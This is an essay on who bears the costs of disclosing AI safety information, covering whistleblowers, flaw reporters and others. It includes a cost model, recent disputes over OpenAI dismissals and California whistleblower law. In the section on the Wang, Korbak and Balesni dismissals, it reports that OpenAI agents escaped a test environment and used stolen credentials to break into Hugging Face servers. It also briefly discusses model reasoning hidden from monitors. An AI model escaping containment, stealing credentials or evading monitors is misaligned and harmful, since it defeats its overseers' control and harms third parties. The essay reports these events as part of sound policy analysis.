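# Who bears the cost of transparency in AI safety, and should they be compensated

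## Why disclosure costs one person and benefits another

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Much of it depends on facts that only a few people know first-hand. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, are the first to see how their systems behave, and their employees see how the companies respond. Independent researchers sometimes find dangerous behaviour that the developers missed. Disclosure means passing safety-relevant information to someone who did not have it, such as a manager, a regulator, an outside expert or the public.

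People who disclose often lose anything from a few weeks of work to a career, while the companies, governments and users who benefit mostly pay nothing. Lawmakers, developers and funders have tried remedies including bans on dismissal, promises not to sue and cash awards. Whether disclosers should also be compensated, and by whom, remains unsettled.

### Who discloses what

Four groups bear most of these losses. Whistleblowers are insiders who report wrongdoing or danger at an organisation where they work or used to work. Their disclosures, such as a skipped test or a hidden incident, benefit regulators, users and anyone the system might have harmed. People who file flaw reports are outsiders who tell a developer about unsafe or insecure behaviour in its AI system, which helps the developer, its users and any rival whose systems share the flaw. Public grantees are people or small groups whose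 grant details are public, either because the funder publishes the amount, purpose or assessment or because the money is public and falls under records laws. They disclose their plans, budgets and sometimes their shortcomings, which helps donors, taxpayers and other applicants. Researchers who report negative results disclose that a method failed or that an expected effect did not appear, which saves others from repeating the work and warns anyone who was relying on the method.

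Some whistleblowers are also researchers. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports insiders at AI companies, counts Timnit Gebru among its whistleblower cases, though her dispute with Google began over a research paper that executives blocked.

### What it costs them

Disclosure has six types of cost: time and effort, legal expenses, lost income or shares, lost access, damage to reputation and career, and distress. The most detailed figures come from whistleblowers outside AI. In *Post-disclosure Survival Strategies*, Kenny and Fotaki surveyed 92 people who had left their role after speaking out. About 40 percent of those who estimated their time had spent more than 1,000 hours on the disclosure and its aftermath. Of the 40 who gave their legal costs, ten had spent over £100,000. Two-thirds of the 60 who gave their earnings before and after reported a fall. The average total cost per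 respondent was £216,987. Kenny and Fotaki recruited respondents through advocacy groups and suspect that these well-connected people had an easier time than most whistleblowers. But the survey also excluded anyone who spoke up and stayed in their role, which raises the average.

At AI companies, shares can matter more than salary. According to AIWI, Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in vested shares, 85 percent of his family's net worth, by leaving OpenAI without signing a non-disparagement agreement. Such a contract forbids criticising a company, even on the basis of public facts.

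Outside researchers can lose access to the system they test, which they need for their research, though they seldom have a job at the company to lose. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) describes terms of service that forbid or discourage the testing that finds flaws, and developers who have targeted researchers or told them to redact findings. Even a welcome report takes work. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, whose forms have from 7 to 53 fields. Recipients do not pass reports on by default, so someone who finds a flaw affecting five developers has to report it five times. Only three of the 12 systems let the reporter stay anonymous.

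Damage to a career can outlast the dispute that caused it. Of the 77 people who told Kenny and Fotaki whether their industry had blacklisted them, 64 percent said they had seen written proof that it had. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, found that whistleblowing harmed the whistleblower's career in 43 to 57 percent of cases and helped it in 17 to 30 percent (the ranges reflect cases where the facts were unclear). Researchers who write up negative results face less visible damage. *Reproducibility* (2025) lists rejection by journals, time lost from other work, and few citations.

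Distress is fairly common but harder to value in money. *The hidden mental health burden of corruption in healthcare*, a research review, cites a study of 27 Dutch whistleblowers in which 85 percent reported severe or very severe symptoms such as anxiety, depression or sleep problems, and 48 percent reached clinical levels.

### Why the beneficiaries do not pay

Economists call something a public good when one person's use of it leaves no less for others and people who don't pay can't be excluded. Published safety information meets both conditions. If a researcher shows that a widely used model gives dangerous medical advice, every hospital can act on the finding, and the researcher can't charge them for it. Selling the information before publication is also difficult, because a buyer can't judge it without hearing it and has no reason to pay afterward. An employee who tried to sell it would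 probably also breach a non-disclosure agreement (a contract that forbids sharing confidential information), and asking the employer for money to keep quiet would look a lot like blackmail.

The result is free riding, which Sawyer (2014), in *The Partnership Called Whistleblowing*, considers as serious for whistleblowers as retaliation. Retaliation here means any punishment for disclosing, such as dismissal, demotion, a lawsuit or loss of shares. Sawyer lists the beneficiaries: the regulator gets information, the politician learns of a failure in governance, the journalist gets an article, and silent colleagues see someone do the right thing without sacrificing anything themselves.

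A developer has reason to pay for a warning about its own product, but only up to the amount that the fault would cost it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many harms from AI fall on third parties, so companies invest too little in reducing them. For the same reason, a company that would bear a tenth of the damage from a fault has a tenth of the incentive to buy a warning that it would have if it bore all the damage.

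A whistleblower's financial loss can be far smaller than the loss that disclosure could prevent. Protect, a British whistleblowing charity, estimated that failures over whistleblowing cost the UK's central government about £178 million in the Post Office scandal, £39 million in the case of the nurse Lucy Letby and £209 million in the collapse of the contractor Carillion. The smallest of these sums is about 180 times the average loss in Kenny and Fotaki's survey. These disasters were picked with hindsight, and an ordinary report prevents nothing on that scale. Lukasz Krupski reported safety problems at Tesla, and AIWI credits his reports with contributing to a recall of two million vehicles. He won two legal cases, received about £10,000 and is still out of work.

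### A model of the decision

A little algebra helps to keep the remedies apart. Let k be the effort and legal expense of disclosing, p the chance of retaliation, and L the loss if retaliation comes. The expected private cost is then

C = k + pL

On the other side, let m be the personal value of speaking out, which includes a clear conscience, a the size of any award, and q the chance of getting it. The private gain is

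G = m + qa

A person who weighs the two discloses when G exceeds C. Society gains when the public value of the disclosure, less any harm it does, exceeds C. Many disclosures can meet the second condition but not the first, which gives the person holding the information good reason to keep quiet even though the public would be better off hearing it. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested that, without protection, anyone who spots a risk before a fix exists may have strong reasons to suppress the information.

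The award a does not appear in society's condition because it only transfers money between parties. Part of L is also a transfer, since shares that an employee forfeits still belong to somebody. So the condition is a little too strict and, if anything, undercounts the disclosures worth having.

As an invented example, suppose an employee faces k = $100,000, p = 0.6 and L = $2 million. Then C = $100,000 + 0.6 × $2 million = $1.3 million. Halving p to 0.3 lowers C to $0.7 million. If speaking out is worth m = $0.5 million to the employee and no award is on offer, the employee stays silent in both cases.

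Three kinds of remedy change different terms. Protection is a rule or promise that lowers the chance of punishment, so it lowers p. One form is a ban on retaliatory dismissal. For outside researchers, the nearest equivalent is a safe harbour, a commitment not to sue, prosecute or ban those who follow stated rules. Compensation is money or help that makes up for a loss caused by disclosing, so it lowers L. Legal aid is compensation that arrives while the bills are still coming in, so it lowers k. A reward is payment for the information itself, regardless of what the discloser lost, and it raises qa.

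| Remedy | Invented change | Cost C | Gain G | Discloses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | $1.3 million | $0.5 million | No |
| Protection | p falls from 0.6 to 0.3 | $0.7 million | $0.5 million | No |
| Compensation | L falls from $2 million to $1 million | $0.7 million | $0.5 million | No |
| Legal aid | k falls from $100,000 to zero | $1.2 million | $0.5 million | No |
| Protection and compensation | both changes above | $0.4 million | $0.5 million | Yes |
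| Award | a 20 percent chance of $5 million | $1.3 million | $1.5 million | Yes |

Because p and L are multiplied, halving either one saves $0.6 million, and then halving the other saves only another $0.3 million. Protection and compensation are therefore partial substitutes, since better protection leaves less to compensate. Legal aid does little for this employee, but it could persuade someone to disclose if their main fear is a lawyer's bill. The value of an award depends on the chance of receiving it, so at one chance in a hundred, the same $5 million adds only $50,000 to G.

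The economic theory paper *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud* concludes that when whistleblowers face a severe risk of retaliation, rewards should be larger and penalties for fraudulent reports tougher. In *Whistleblowing*, a survey of law and economics research, Bigus and Momsen (2023) report that rewards strengthen the incentive to expose misconduct but may have unwelcome side effects, while protection reduces the personal harm to whistleblowers.

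The terms differ in importance for the other groups. For an author of negative results, pL is usually close to zero and nearly all the cost is k, the weeks of writing. *Publication Design with Incentives in Mind* (2025) models a researcher who may not run an expensive study if journals print only surprising findings because readers' attention is limited. Its remedy is a repository that accepts unsurprising findings and gives a guaranteed reward that rises with the cost of the study, which amounts to an award with q = 1. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) adds that leaving failures unpublished made sense when finding a record of one was harder than repeating it, and that large language models have reversed this. If so, the public value of negative results has risen while the author's k has stayed much the same, and the gap between them has widened. Public grantees fit the model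 least well, since hostile scrutiny can hurt them even when nobody means to retaliate.

### Where the model falls short

The first problem is measuring p. Beri and Baker found retaliation in 57 to 67 percent of their cases, but they drew those cases from lists of famous whistleblowers. New Zealand's Office of the Ombudsman, in *Ombudsman survey participants raise job losses, bullying and harassment*, reports that more than half of people who said they had made a protected disclosure felt they had suffered retaliation, while 29 percent said they had lost their job. The formula should not combine the chance of any retaliation, including harassment, with the loss from the worst kind. Unjust dismissal occurred in only 20 to 30 percent of Beri and Baker's cases. With p at 0.25, the invented employee's cost would be $0.6 million, less than half the original figure.

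Employees do not know p, the risk of retaliation. Interviews for *Call on AI Companies*, a campaign for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, found that many insiders neither understood nor trusted the internal channels. One expected "subtle, indirect consequences" more than dismissal, and nobody counts these. Even when an employee is openly dismissed, it can be unclear whether the dismissal was retaliation. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the company cited a breach of trust, while the three accused it of putting corporate interests ahead of safety. A law that halves the true risk will not change anyone's decision unless their estimate of the risk also changes.

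One person's risk also depends on what others do. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (2026) models whistleblowing in Britain's health service. In the model, the whistleblower gains if the report is validated and is punished if it is not, and colleagues decide whether to support the whistleblower knowing that they may be investigated themselves. *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device* (2026) argues that L, the loss from disclosing, can fall as more people speak together, because punishing a large group is costly and visible, though it treats the size of that effect as an open empirical question.

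At least 26 of Beri and Baker's 30 whistleblowers had a partly moral motive and eight had a financial one, although only four reported through a procedure that could have paid them. The model can include conscience in m, but putting a dollar figure on it is artificial. *An economic model of whistle-blower policy* (Heyes and Kapur, 2009) also finds that the best policy depends on what motivates people to report. Someone with a very large m will speak whatever they stand to lose, so compensating them afterwards doesn't change their decision and has to be justified on grounds of fairness.

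Finally, some disclosures do harm. *A theory of whistleblower rewards* (Givati) accounts for the risk that rewards draw false reports. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026), which models AI laboratories rather than individuals, finds that even true reports can do harm. When a laboratory publishes verified evidence of a danger, defenders patch their systems, but a rival infers that the laboratory has probably made progress and may speed up its own research. Subsidising such warnings produces more of them and makes the rival more likely to accelerate after each one, so over a certain range total acceleration grows with the square of the laboratory's gain from reporting. If a laboratory gains from a warning only by avoiding an accident that would hurt it too, it will warn only when doing so lowers the risk on balance. Outside payment can lead it to warn even when that raises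 the risk. In Ding's model, a subsidy reduces accidents only if it is capped and the laboratory's own stake in avoiding them is small.

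## What AI company employees lose by speaking out

Most of the well-known disputes between a frontier developer and employees who raised safety concerns have happened at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. OpenAI may treat such employees worse than its rivals do, or journalists may watch it more closely. Its cases are useful evidence about L, the size of the loss when things go wrong, but poor evidence about p, the chance of retaliation, because nobody counts the employees who raised a concern and faced no retaliation.

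### The exit agreements of 2024

OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity, a stake in the company that vests (becomes the employee's own) in instalments. Until May 2024, it asked departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, and anyone who refused could lose equity that had already vested. Admitting that the agreement existed would also have breached it, which helps explain why outsiders took so long to hear of it.

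Employers often ask departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, but they normally offer extra money for the signature. At OpenAI, employees risked losing money they had already earned if they refused to sign. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, with nearly $2 million at stake. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), an opinion article that calls for stronger federal law, argues that the law gave him little protection and that OpenAI backed down because of media coverage.

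Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote at the time that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the clause. Even if no one lost equity, the threat may have led some people to sign and stay quiet, and there is no way to find out what they would otherwise have said.

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws gave them little help, because those laws protect people who report illegal activity and many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked AI companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators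 and independent experts, and to support open criticism. They also asked companies to promise not to retaliate against anyone who publishes confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. This last request goes much further than the others, because a company that agreed to it would have to let employees judge when to reveal some of its secrets.

OpenAI answered that it already had an anonymous hotline. Six of the 13 signers left their names off the letter, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

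Kokotajlo also described less formal pressure. He told Fortune (2024) that people at OpenAI who tried to publish research on the risks of very capable AI faced a "chilling effect", and that communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. This is one former employee's impression, but if it is accurate, some of the burden falls on people who stay at the company and never appear in any list of whistleblowers.

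### A safety executive's dismissal

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to the launch of an "adult mode" for ChatGPT and raising concerns about child safety. The company said that her departure was unrelated to those objections and that it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, an accusation she denies.

Sayidali and colleagues point out that hardly anyone could prove this was retaliation. The timing is almost the only public evidence, and it proves little. A company that wanted a pretext would probably act soon after the objection, but a genuine complaint could also have been resolved that month. In either case, the stated reason harms her, because future employers who look her up will find an allegation of discrimination before they find anything about child safety.

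### The dismissal of Wang, Korbak and Balesni

The dispute with the most public detail arose from a security breach. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped from a test environment. ABC News reports that the agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then let in two outside groups for six days: METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI. Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

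On 1 October *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed all three. In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Forlini (2026) quotes the company as saying they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Nolan (2026) writes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that they were accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation and that, according to Bloomberg, some of it concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI did not name the organisation.

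The three replied on 8 October with an open letter to the bodies that oversee safety at the company. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, give a separate explanation for each of them:

- **Korbak** worked on an investigation without precedent, during which OpenAI was still developing its policies. He says he made every effort to follow them as they then stood. On X he added that OpenAI told him, orally and without details, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. A security guard took his badge and walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
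- **Balesni** was seeking commitments from several AI companies to keep their models monitorable, meaning that people can still check what a model is doing, for instance by reading its written reasoning. He says that he discussed this with board members and top executives, checked in with his managers and removed sensitive details from documents before he shared them.
- **Wang** says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. When she opened a sensitive email by accident, she reported it to the executive within minutes.

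They also denied leaking to *The Information*, a technology news site, for a September article about OpenAI's Astra model. They wrote that the article had undermined their own work. They had also heard rumours about a shared board-level memo, which OpenAI had never raised with them.

OpenAI answered the next day. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes its statement, which cited "a thorough investigation" and violations of "clear policies". NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. OpenAI also shared with NPR an internal memo in which a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The memo expressed strong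 agreement with the letter's recommendations, which were to proceed with placing outside auditors inside the company, keep models monitorable, and support open dialogue with outside safety researchers.

The two accounts are more compatible than they seem. Korbak and Balesni do not deny sharing material with outsiders, which they regard as part of their jobs, but they deny exceeding their mandates or giving away company secrets. They repeatedly cite the norms of the time, while OpenAI cites its policies. An employee can follow a workplace's norms and still break its policies, particularly if the policies are changing from week to week. If that is what happened, dismissal looks harsh. But the letter explains only one episode or line of work for each person, whereas OpenAI alleges repeated violations. The company has not described those violations, so the three can hardly rebut them.

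According to later reports, OpenAI checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, with Ryan Greenblatt, who was then at Redwood Research (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). Someone leaking secrets would want their messages to disappear, but so would many people who just like privacy, and they couldn't use the deleted messages to clear their names. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) says the researchers were suspected of leaking model designs to an outside expert. It also notes that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room, so the company had some reason to worry about leaks.

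Koch (2026), writing with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly dismissed people for allegedly doing so. Altman had said on 12 September that giving independent evaluators "employee-like access" was a great idea, and OpenAI's president had signed a White House accord on outside auditing two days before the dismissals.

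This argument is weaker than it sounds, because a company can invite auditors in without letting each employee decide what they see. Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the think tank LawAI, who knows of no law that protects disclosures to private safety organisations and thinks there probably shouldn't be one. He adds that this doesn't make the dismissals right, and he withholds judgement until more facts are known. Korbak's case is the hardest for OpenAI to defend on the public facts, because OpenAI had asked METR to investigate and had made him the contact.

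Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman on 29 October. They called the three researchers "apparent whistleblowers" and asked him to promise not to dismiss employees who share safety information. They also asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, why this was grounds for dismissal, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. The deadline for answers was 13 November. No reply, lawsuit or settlement appears to have become public by early December 2026.

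The researchers lost their jobs and gained a public reputation, deserved or not, for mishandling secrets. Their letter gives no figure for lost pay or shares. They seem more worried about their former colleagues, who they say are now afraid to speak. "If conduct that was considered normal last month now constitutes grounds for sudden dismissal", they write, everyone at OpenAI has to guess what is allowed. Nobody has measured this fear, and recently dismissed employees are not neutral witnesses to it. Still, the mechanism is plausible, because an employee who can't tell which conversations are safe will probably avoid some that are, and the employee's estimate of p rises even for disclosures that the company would have welcomed.

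### What earlier whistleblowers went through

Employees of AI companies can't learn what usually happens to people who speak out from a few cases at one company. The most thorough attempt to find out for them is a dataset Beri and Baker built to help governments design a whistleblower office for AI. They drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one from the Government Accountability Project, an American advocacy group, and one from Wikipedia. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. For each case, they spent 90 to 180 minutes reading interviews, news reports and academic work, and filled in 58 fields.

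In each range below, the lower figure counts only the confirmed cases, and the upper figure assumes that every unclear case would count too.

| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Any retaliation | 57–67% |
| Harassment | 27–37% |
| Unjust dismissal | 20–30% |
| Death threats | 13–23% |
| Career harmed | 43–57% |
| Career little changed | 23–40% |
| Career helped | 17–30% |
| Moral motive | at least 87% |
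| Grudge as a motive | at least 33% |
| Financial motive | 27% |
| Deterrent: fear of retaliation | 43–83% |
| Deterrent: social pressure | 47–77% |
| Deterrent: doubt that anyone would act | 40–83% |

The typical whistleblower in the sample was 45, well educated and fairly senior at a very large organisation. At least two-thirds made a first report within a year of discovering the problem. Half first reported it inside their organisation, but at least 83 percent made their last report to someone outside it. Many had therefore tried their own management first, so an outside disclosure does not by itself show that an employee failed to use the proper channels, even if the company describes it that way.

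The figure for moral motives may be too high, because whistleblowers have reason to present themselves as altruists. Beri and Baker tried to correct for this by comparing several people's accounts of each case. They also cite a 2010 study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers, who gave integrity, justice and altruism as their main motives even though their lawsuits could have earned them 15 to 25 percent of the money recovered. Those motives were also self-reported, so the study doesn't remove the doubt.

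The larger problem is that a list of notable whistleblowers is likely to overrepresent people who suffered retaliation, because a dismissal or a death threat makes a better news story than a polite meeting. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people who report wrongdoing, suppose 100 suffer retaliation. If one in ten of those 100 becomes famous, but only one in a hundred of the other 900, the list will hold ten people who suffered retaliation and nine who did not. Anyone who sampled from it would find a retaliation rate of about 53 percent, when the true rate is 10 percent.

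Nobody knows whether the real distortion is that large. Beri and Baker acknowledge the bias towards famous cases and argue that some of their other patterns match studies without it. They distrust their own figure for anonymity: only four of the 30 sought it, presumably because anonymous whistleblowers seldom become famous. (Two of the four had their identities exposed anyway.)

The sample also includes only people whose reports succeeded. It leaves out anyone who reported a danger, got nowhere and lost their career, so it could understate the losses. It also leaves out people who kept quiet, although Beri and Baker noted what they could about silent colleagues. That makes the data a weak guide to what gets people to speak. Even if 87 percent of whistleblowers had moral motives, those motives may have been just as common among people who said nothing.

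Thirty cases is also a very small sample. Even for the two lists alone, a standard 95 percent confidence interval that accounts for the unclear cases puts the retaliation rate anywhere from about 39 to 81 percent. The data do show that severe retaliation happens in many industries and that whistleblowers can lose their careers even when they win the argument, but they are too limited for an AI employee to treat as odds of retaliation.

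### Costs particular to AI work

AI company employees stand to lose more than whistleblowers elsewhere for several reasons, starting with their pay. Shares in a private company can't be sold on a stock exchange, so the holder usually has to wait for a sale that the company arranges or permits. A former employee may therefore depend on the company's goodwill for years after leaving. Kokotajlo's equity made up most of his family's wealth, and he couldn't have spread the risk by selling some of it whenever he liked.

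OpenAI's 2024 retreat covered only vested equity. A hypothetical employee with a $4 million grant that vests evenly over four years would keep $1.5 million and forfeit $2.5 million if dismissed after 18 months. The company wouldn't need to take anything back. Because employees forfeit unvested equity after any dismissal, the loss doesn't look like retaliation. Someone who plans to speak out can reduce the loss by waiting for more equity to vest, but this delays the warning.

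The second is the small number of employers. Only a few companies train frontier models, and Beri and Baker expect serious social consequences in an industry where many people know each other. However, the companies compete fiercely for researchers. Altman claimed in 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, and somebody in that much demand should not be out of work for long. Safety researchers can also move to nonprofits and government institutes. Balesni helped found one such organisation, Apollo Research, and Wang led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute before returning to OpenAI. But a reputation for leaking could put off the employers with the most secrets. Someone who moves to an outside group also loses the daily access to unreleased systems that made their warnings valuable, and gets access more like METR's six days.

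A foreign employee may also lose the right to stay in the country. In the United States, a worker on an H-1B visa, the main visa for skilled staff, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave. Proving that a dismissal was retaliation takes far longer, so even a worker who eventually wins might have to pursue the case from abroad. A spouse and children whose visas depend on the same job would have to leave too.

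The last loss arises because, in AI, the danger and the trade secret are often the same fact. An accountant can usually report a fraud without revealing anything a competitor would want. But suppose a new AI model does less of its reasoning in readable text, so monitors miss more of what it is doing. A researcher can't warn people about this without saying something about how the model works. Leaving out the design makes the warning vague and easy for the company to dismiss, but including it probably breaches the researcher's contract. The company also has a legitimate interest in secrecy, since a detailed warning can help rivals copy the advance.

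In the spring of 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on AI safety, and Pavel Izmailov, who worked on reasoning, for allegedly leaking information. Woo and Palazzolo, reporting for *The Information*, could not establish what the two had leaked. *OpenAI #8*, by the blogger thezvi, summarises the account Aschenbrenner gave later. He says he had shared a planning memo with outside researchers six months earlier, after taking out the confidential parts. When he asked what the leak was, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work) by 2027 or 2028, which he says was already public. OpenAI also called him unforthcoming because he couldn't remember everyone he had sent the memo to. This is only his side, but it closely resembles Balesni's account two years later. Both men thought that removing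 the sensitive details had made a document safe to share, and both lost their jobs in a dispute over sensitive information.

The interviews behind *Call on AI Companies* can't show what share of AI employees would accept these risks to report a danger, but petitions offer a rough clue. No current OpenAI employee signed the Right to Warn letter by name in 2024. By the autumn of 2026, according to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support ways of slowing AI development. Staff may have become bolder or more alarmed. It is also much safer to sign a petition with hundreds of colleagues, particularly one that calls for a policy and reveals no secrets.

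Employees can avoid breaching confidentiality by warning only their managers, but the managers can ignore them. According to the House Democrats' letter, which cites *The New York Times*, two OpenAI employees told executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Constantin reports that the lawmakers also complained that OpenAI had left the warnings out of its reply to an earlier letter Casar sent in August.

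## Laws and services that protect whistleblowers

Suppose one of the OpenAI employees who warned executives about poor monitoring had gone to a government agency, and OpenAI had fired them for it. Their main legal recourse would have been a retaliation claim, which seeks money or reinstatement from an employer that punished an employee for a disclosure. Employees can file this claim only after they have been punished, so the remedy usually comes long after they have lost their income.

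### How a retaliation claim works

An employee who brings a claim has to clear several hurdles:

1. The law must cover the person. Many statutes leave out contractors, and some protect only employees in certain jobs.
2. The law must cover the subject. Most state laws protect only reports of illegal conduct, so a warning about a lawful danger may not count.
3. The employee must have told someone on the law's list of recipients, usually a manager or a government body.
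4. The employee must prove a link between the disclosure and the punishment. California and several federal statutes use a two-stage test. The employee shows that the disclosure was probably a contributing factor in the employer's decision, even if other reasons mattered more. The employer must then show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing anyway.
5. An agency or court must reach a decision, which can take years.
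6. A winner may get lost pay, damages, legal fees and the old job back.

CalMatters (2023) reported on a successful claim. Lizzet Aguilar, who worked at a McDonald's in Los Angeles, complained to state and county officials in 2020 that staff had to work without masks. The restaurant fired her that September. In February 2023, 29 months later, a state hearing officer ruled that it owed her more than $14,700 for lost hours, plus back pay and $10,000 in penalties. By then she had run up debts and taken a job at another McDonald's farther from home. The ruling also entitled her to her old job, but months later she was still waiting to start.

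AI researchers have more savings than restaurant workers, but some have less time. A dismissed worker on an H-1B visa generally has 60 days to find another sponsor, far less than those 29 months.

### California's general law

Most frontier developers have their headquarters in California, so the state's general whistleblower law, Labor Code section 1102.5, matters more to their employees than any federal statute. The law, as published in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024), protects employees in every industry who report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of a law or regulation. They can report it to a government agency, to someone with authority over them, or to a colleague with the power to investigate or correct it. Employees remain protected if they make a reasonable mistake about the law.

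An employee who wins can recover damages, legal fees and a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, which goes to the employee, not the state. Seyfarth Shaw's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024), a law firm's guide for employers, notes that the California Supreme Court settled on the two-stage test of proof in 2022. This test is fairly generous to employees.

Since January 2024, if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of certain protected acts, California presumes retaliation and the employer has to rebut it. The law firm Liebert Cassidy Whitmore notes that the section containing this rule covers some whistleblowing under section 1102.5. Business groups had opposed the change. A lobbyist for the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators that most judges would already infer retaliation from a dismissal the day after a complaint, but that at 60 or 90 days they tend to look at what else happened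 in between. Her point is fair for weak claims, but an employer with a real reason for the dismissal can still prove it.

The employee also generally has only one year to file a complaint with California's Labor Commissioner, according to the state Department of Industrial Relations' *Laws that Prohibit Retaliation and Discrimination*.

For AI employees, the main weakness of section 1102.5 is that it protects only reports of lawbreaking. An employee who learns that a model can help someone build a weapon may be unable to cite a law that was broken.

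### What SB 53 adds

Since January 2026, SB 53, California's frontier AI law, has protected some reports of danger even when nobody has broken the law. It defines that danger narrowly, as a "catastrophic risk". According to Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, this is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

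This protection applies only to a "covered employee", meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that it is not yet clear whom this phrase covers. It might cover everyone who works on information security, since the theft of a model can be a critical safety incident, or only part of the safety team. Contractors are not protected in either case, though companies often hire them to test models.

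San Francisco Public Press reported that early drafts of the law protected contractors and board members, but amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025 removed those protections. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, said companies had worried about trade secrets and about employees using the protections unfairly.

A covered employee can report a catastrophic risk before anything happens, so the newspaper goes too far when it describes the law as mostly protecting reports made after someone has been hurt. Most of the critical safety incidents in the law do involve actual harm, but that definition is used to determine which employees the law covers. An employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists, although one critic told the newspaper that a whistleblower would need a "crystal ball" to prove how much damage a flaw would cause. Still, few employees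 could say with confidence whether a new kind of failure threatens 40 people or 60.

Many serious concerns fall outside the definition. The objections to ChatGPT's "adult mode" that preceded an OpenAI executive's dismissal almost certainly would not qualify, although section 1102.5 could protect someone who reasonably believed the product broke a child-protection law. LawAI adds that SB 53 does not cover human-directed cyberattacks, however large.

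SB 53 may help whistleblowers more by widening what section 1102.5 covers than through its own protections. The law requires large frontier developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) to publish a safety framework and follow it, and it forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Because breaking these rules is illegal, section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports a breach, whatever their job. If a company promised in its framework to monitor new models during tests, an employee who saw it skip the monitoring could report it without estimating how many people might die.

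The enacted text, which FindLaw reproduces, also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made a report and quarterly updates to its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. LawAI found that an employee needs only good faith to use the channel but needs reasonable cause to claim protection from retaliation. So someone with an honest but poorly supported worry could use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under SB 53. The law also does not expressly stop a company from trying to work out who wrote a report.

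SB 53 offers one remedy that can come early, a temporary court order that might keep the employee in the job. A court can issue the order once there is reasonable cause to believe that retaliation occurred. The judge must consider the chilling effect on colleagues, and the order stays in force during an appeal. The company can still dismiss the employee for unrelated conduct, so the two sides will probably argue at this stage about whether the conduct is unrelated.

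The penalty for retaliation remains $10,000. A company at the threshold of $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much in about ten minutes. Damages and legal fees could cost it far more, but only if the employee sues and wins.

### Trade secrets

Protection from dismissal does not by itself stop an employer from suing a whistleblower over the information they disclosed. According to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has since 2016 given immunity from civil and criminal liability to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

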